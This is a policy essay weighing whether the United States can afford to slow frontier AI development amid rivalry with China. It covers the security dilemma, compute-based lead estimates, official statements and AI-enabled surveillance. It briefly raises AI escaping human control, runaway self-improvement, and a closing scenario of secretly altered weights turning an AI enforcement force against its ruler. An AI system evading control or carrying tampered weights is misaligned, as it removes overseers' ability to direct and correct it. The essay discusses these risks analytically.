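An owner that avoids accidents can still make itself less safe by frightening a rival. Suppose the United States builds data centres to run copies that look for flaws in American software. China can photograph the buildings from space, but it can't see what the copies are doing. Copies that can find flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit, so a cautious Chinese planner will assume the copies are meant for attack and add more AI, and American planners will then assume the same about the Chinese build-up.

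Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are unusually hard to tell apart, though some uses are plainly defensive. For example, when Mozilla publishes a security fix for Firefox, the fix protects Chinese users as well as American ones.

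In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei what the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and thinks Beijing could see it as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort.

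Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. He wants democracies to have enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves, which is close to the old doctrine of sufficiency. He thinks an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems couldn't detect or repair.

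He is less fair when he says that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes China's AI will obey its government. In the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

China's reaction to Amodei's essay illustrates the dilemma. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation, but also called for continued restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington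 was also restricting China's access to compute.

Public statements like these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Restrictions make cooperation harder but don't rule it out. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage AI security risks, and the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that cheating couldn't bring an existential military advantage. He thinks a broad limit on the rate of progress would be much harder to achieve because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. That incentive depends on how much a cheater would gain from having more AI. The 1985 proposal for 2,000 warheads on each side was fairly easy to police because a secret build-up would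 have changed little. A secret data centre would likewise be nearly harmless if more AI changed little, but a single violation might be decisive if more AI could set off rapid self-improvement.

### What slowing down might cost

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. A government might, for example, cap the compute that laboratories use for research. He assumes this would be good for safety and asks only whether the United States could do it without putting itself at too great a strategic disadvantage.

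His argument relies on compute making a leading American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's, as he thinks it does. His figures imply that if the American laboratory halved its research compute, its research would slow by about 30 percent and still be roughly 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's. It could give up about 70 percent of its compute before the two speeds were equal.

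Going as fast as possible also causes delays. Parrack says that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Suppose a laboratory running at full speed loses two months a year to such setbacks, and working more slowly would reduce the loss to half a month. It could then work at 87 percent of full speed and make the same progress over the year. Nobody has measured how many setbacks working more slowly would prevent, so the benefit might be smaller.

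Parrack adds that laboratories could use the time gained by pacing to protect themselves against spies. The American lead is worth little if China can steal the weights, and the companies are not on course to withstand a determined government. Pacing could therefore shorten the lead but make it more secure. His argument is weaker if export controls fail and China gets many more chips.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits laboratories' compute or how much AI they use to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last.

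By the earlier rule for converting compute into months, giving up half their compute would cut the top American laboratories' lead from 6.5 months to between 3.3 and 4.9, depending on how much of the loss distillation offsets. Giving up three-quarters would leave them with a lead of at most 3.3 months, and perhaps no lead. The rule can't be used to estimate how much of their lead they would lose by restricting AI's role in research. That loss could be larger if self-improvement has become the main source of progress.

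In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep improving their models but hold them back longer for safety tests. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six more months to learn from each new model, so the true gap between the two countries might stay the same or even widen. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese competitors would gain all of them.

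A release delay would do little to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A delay gives society more time to prepare for public models but does not reduce the risks inside the laboratories. Limits on research are more likely to reduce those risks, but they would also shrink the lead more than a release delay would.

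Recent restrictions may have given the United States more room to slow its own AI development by delaying its Chinese rivals. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of defences against distillation. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. However, the restrictions also make China more suspicious of American motives.

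Amodei now seems more confident that the United States has room to slow down. In his September essay, he warned that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

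### The case against any slowdown

President Trump rejects an AI slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepts that some regulation is necessary, but worries about losing America's edge over China and says that winning would help address the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he called the companies' concerns "a hoax". Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, also considers the dangers overblown.

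Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the most extreme version of the strategic argument. In NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he says that "nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI", not even American military defences, and that China won't pause. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimates the American lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

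Suppose that slowing down raises the chance of China taking the lead by x and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by y. If China taking the lead would do the United States harm L, and a catastrophe would do it harm D, slowing down is worthwhile when yD is greater than xL. Bessent's argument makes L enormous, but that doesn't settle the matter, because D may be enormous too. If L and D are equal, and a slowdown raises the chance of China taking the lead by two percentage points but lowers the chance of catastrophe by three, the United States should slow down.

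Bessent probably also overstates L, because U.S. nuclear forces could still protect the country's own territory even if it had fallen behind. A lost month raises x only if it makes a Chinese lead more likely, which a modest slowdown might not do. But opponents of pacing have good reason to distrust precise estimates. The distillation figures rest on little evidence, and if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a delay that looked small in advance could be decisive.

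Sacks also argues that companies can slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors, who could take the same risks in its place. He suspects that Amodei's proposal is an attempt to burden newer competitors with rules. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic might benefit from such rules, but the evidence from Hugging Face doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

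Supporters of a large lead often present it as a safety measure. *The free world must prevail*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because rivals in a close race will abandon caution. Anthropic likewise expects close competition to discourage careful testing. If so, a lead makes its owner safer only if the owner is willing to give up some of it to be careful. Qian fears that this will never happen, because Americans judge how large a lead they need more by how threatening China seems than by measured abilities. The need to get ahead first could then become a permanent argument against regulation.

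### Control over a population

A government can also use its AI against its own people, who have no comparable supply of chips. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments' "dependence on human enforcers" has always limited surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that people alone couldn't manage.

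AI copies are much cheaper than human enforcers for work such as reading messages, and while humans can refuse orders, a government could try to train the copies never to refuse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* summarises Amodei's worst case, a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does or says. Once a government could see all of that, more AI would not help it see more.

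A rough calculation suggests that the reading, at least, is feasible. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. Reading all of it once would require processing about 430 million tokens a second. By the simple estimate used earlier for running copies, a model with 10¹¹ active parameters would need about 290,000 H100-class chips to do this. That is about 2 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and a smaller model would need less. Collecting the words would be a separate problem.

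After that, having more copies reread the same words would add little. A better model might still help by making fewer mistakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising opposition in a population of 1.4 billion, and the system correctly identifies 99 percent of them but also accuses 1 percent of everyone else. It would accuse about 14 million innocent people, roughly 100 for every real organiser. Cutting the rate of false accusations to 0.1 percent would lower that to 1.4 million, though a government that rules by fear may not mind accusing innocent people.

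As long as police and soldiers make the arrests, even a government with perfect surveillance depends on people who might refuse. Armed drones or robots could remove that dependence, and the value of AI to the government might jump once it had enough of these machines to survive a mutiny. More machines beyond that would add little to its control. The benefit of more AI for repression therefore probably does level off, but only once the government no longer needs the consent of the people who carry out its orders.

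An American lead in AI would do little to prevent this, because a government could read everyone's messages with a model a year behind the best. Anthropic is right that better models would make repression cheaper and more sophisticated, but keeping China behind would at most delay abilities that Chinese models will soon have anyway. The same danger exists in any country whose government has enough chips and access to its citizens' communications.

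The ruler would not necessarily be safer either. Soldiers usually have to decide one by one whether to join a coup, and each of them risks punishment if too few others do. But if the force were made up of identical AI copies, anyone who secretly changed the weights before the government distributed them could turn the whole force against the ruler at once.
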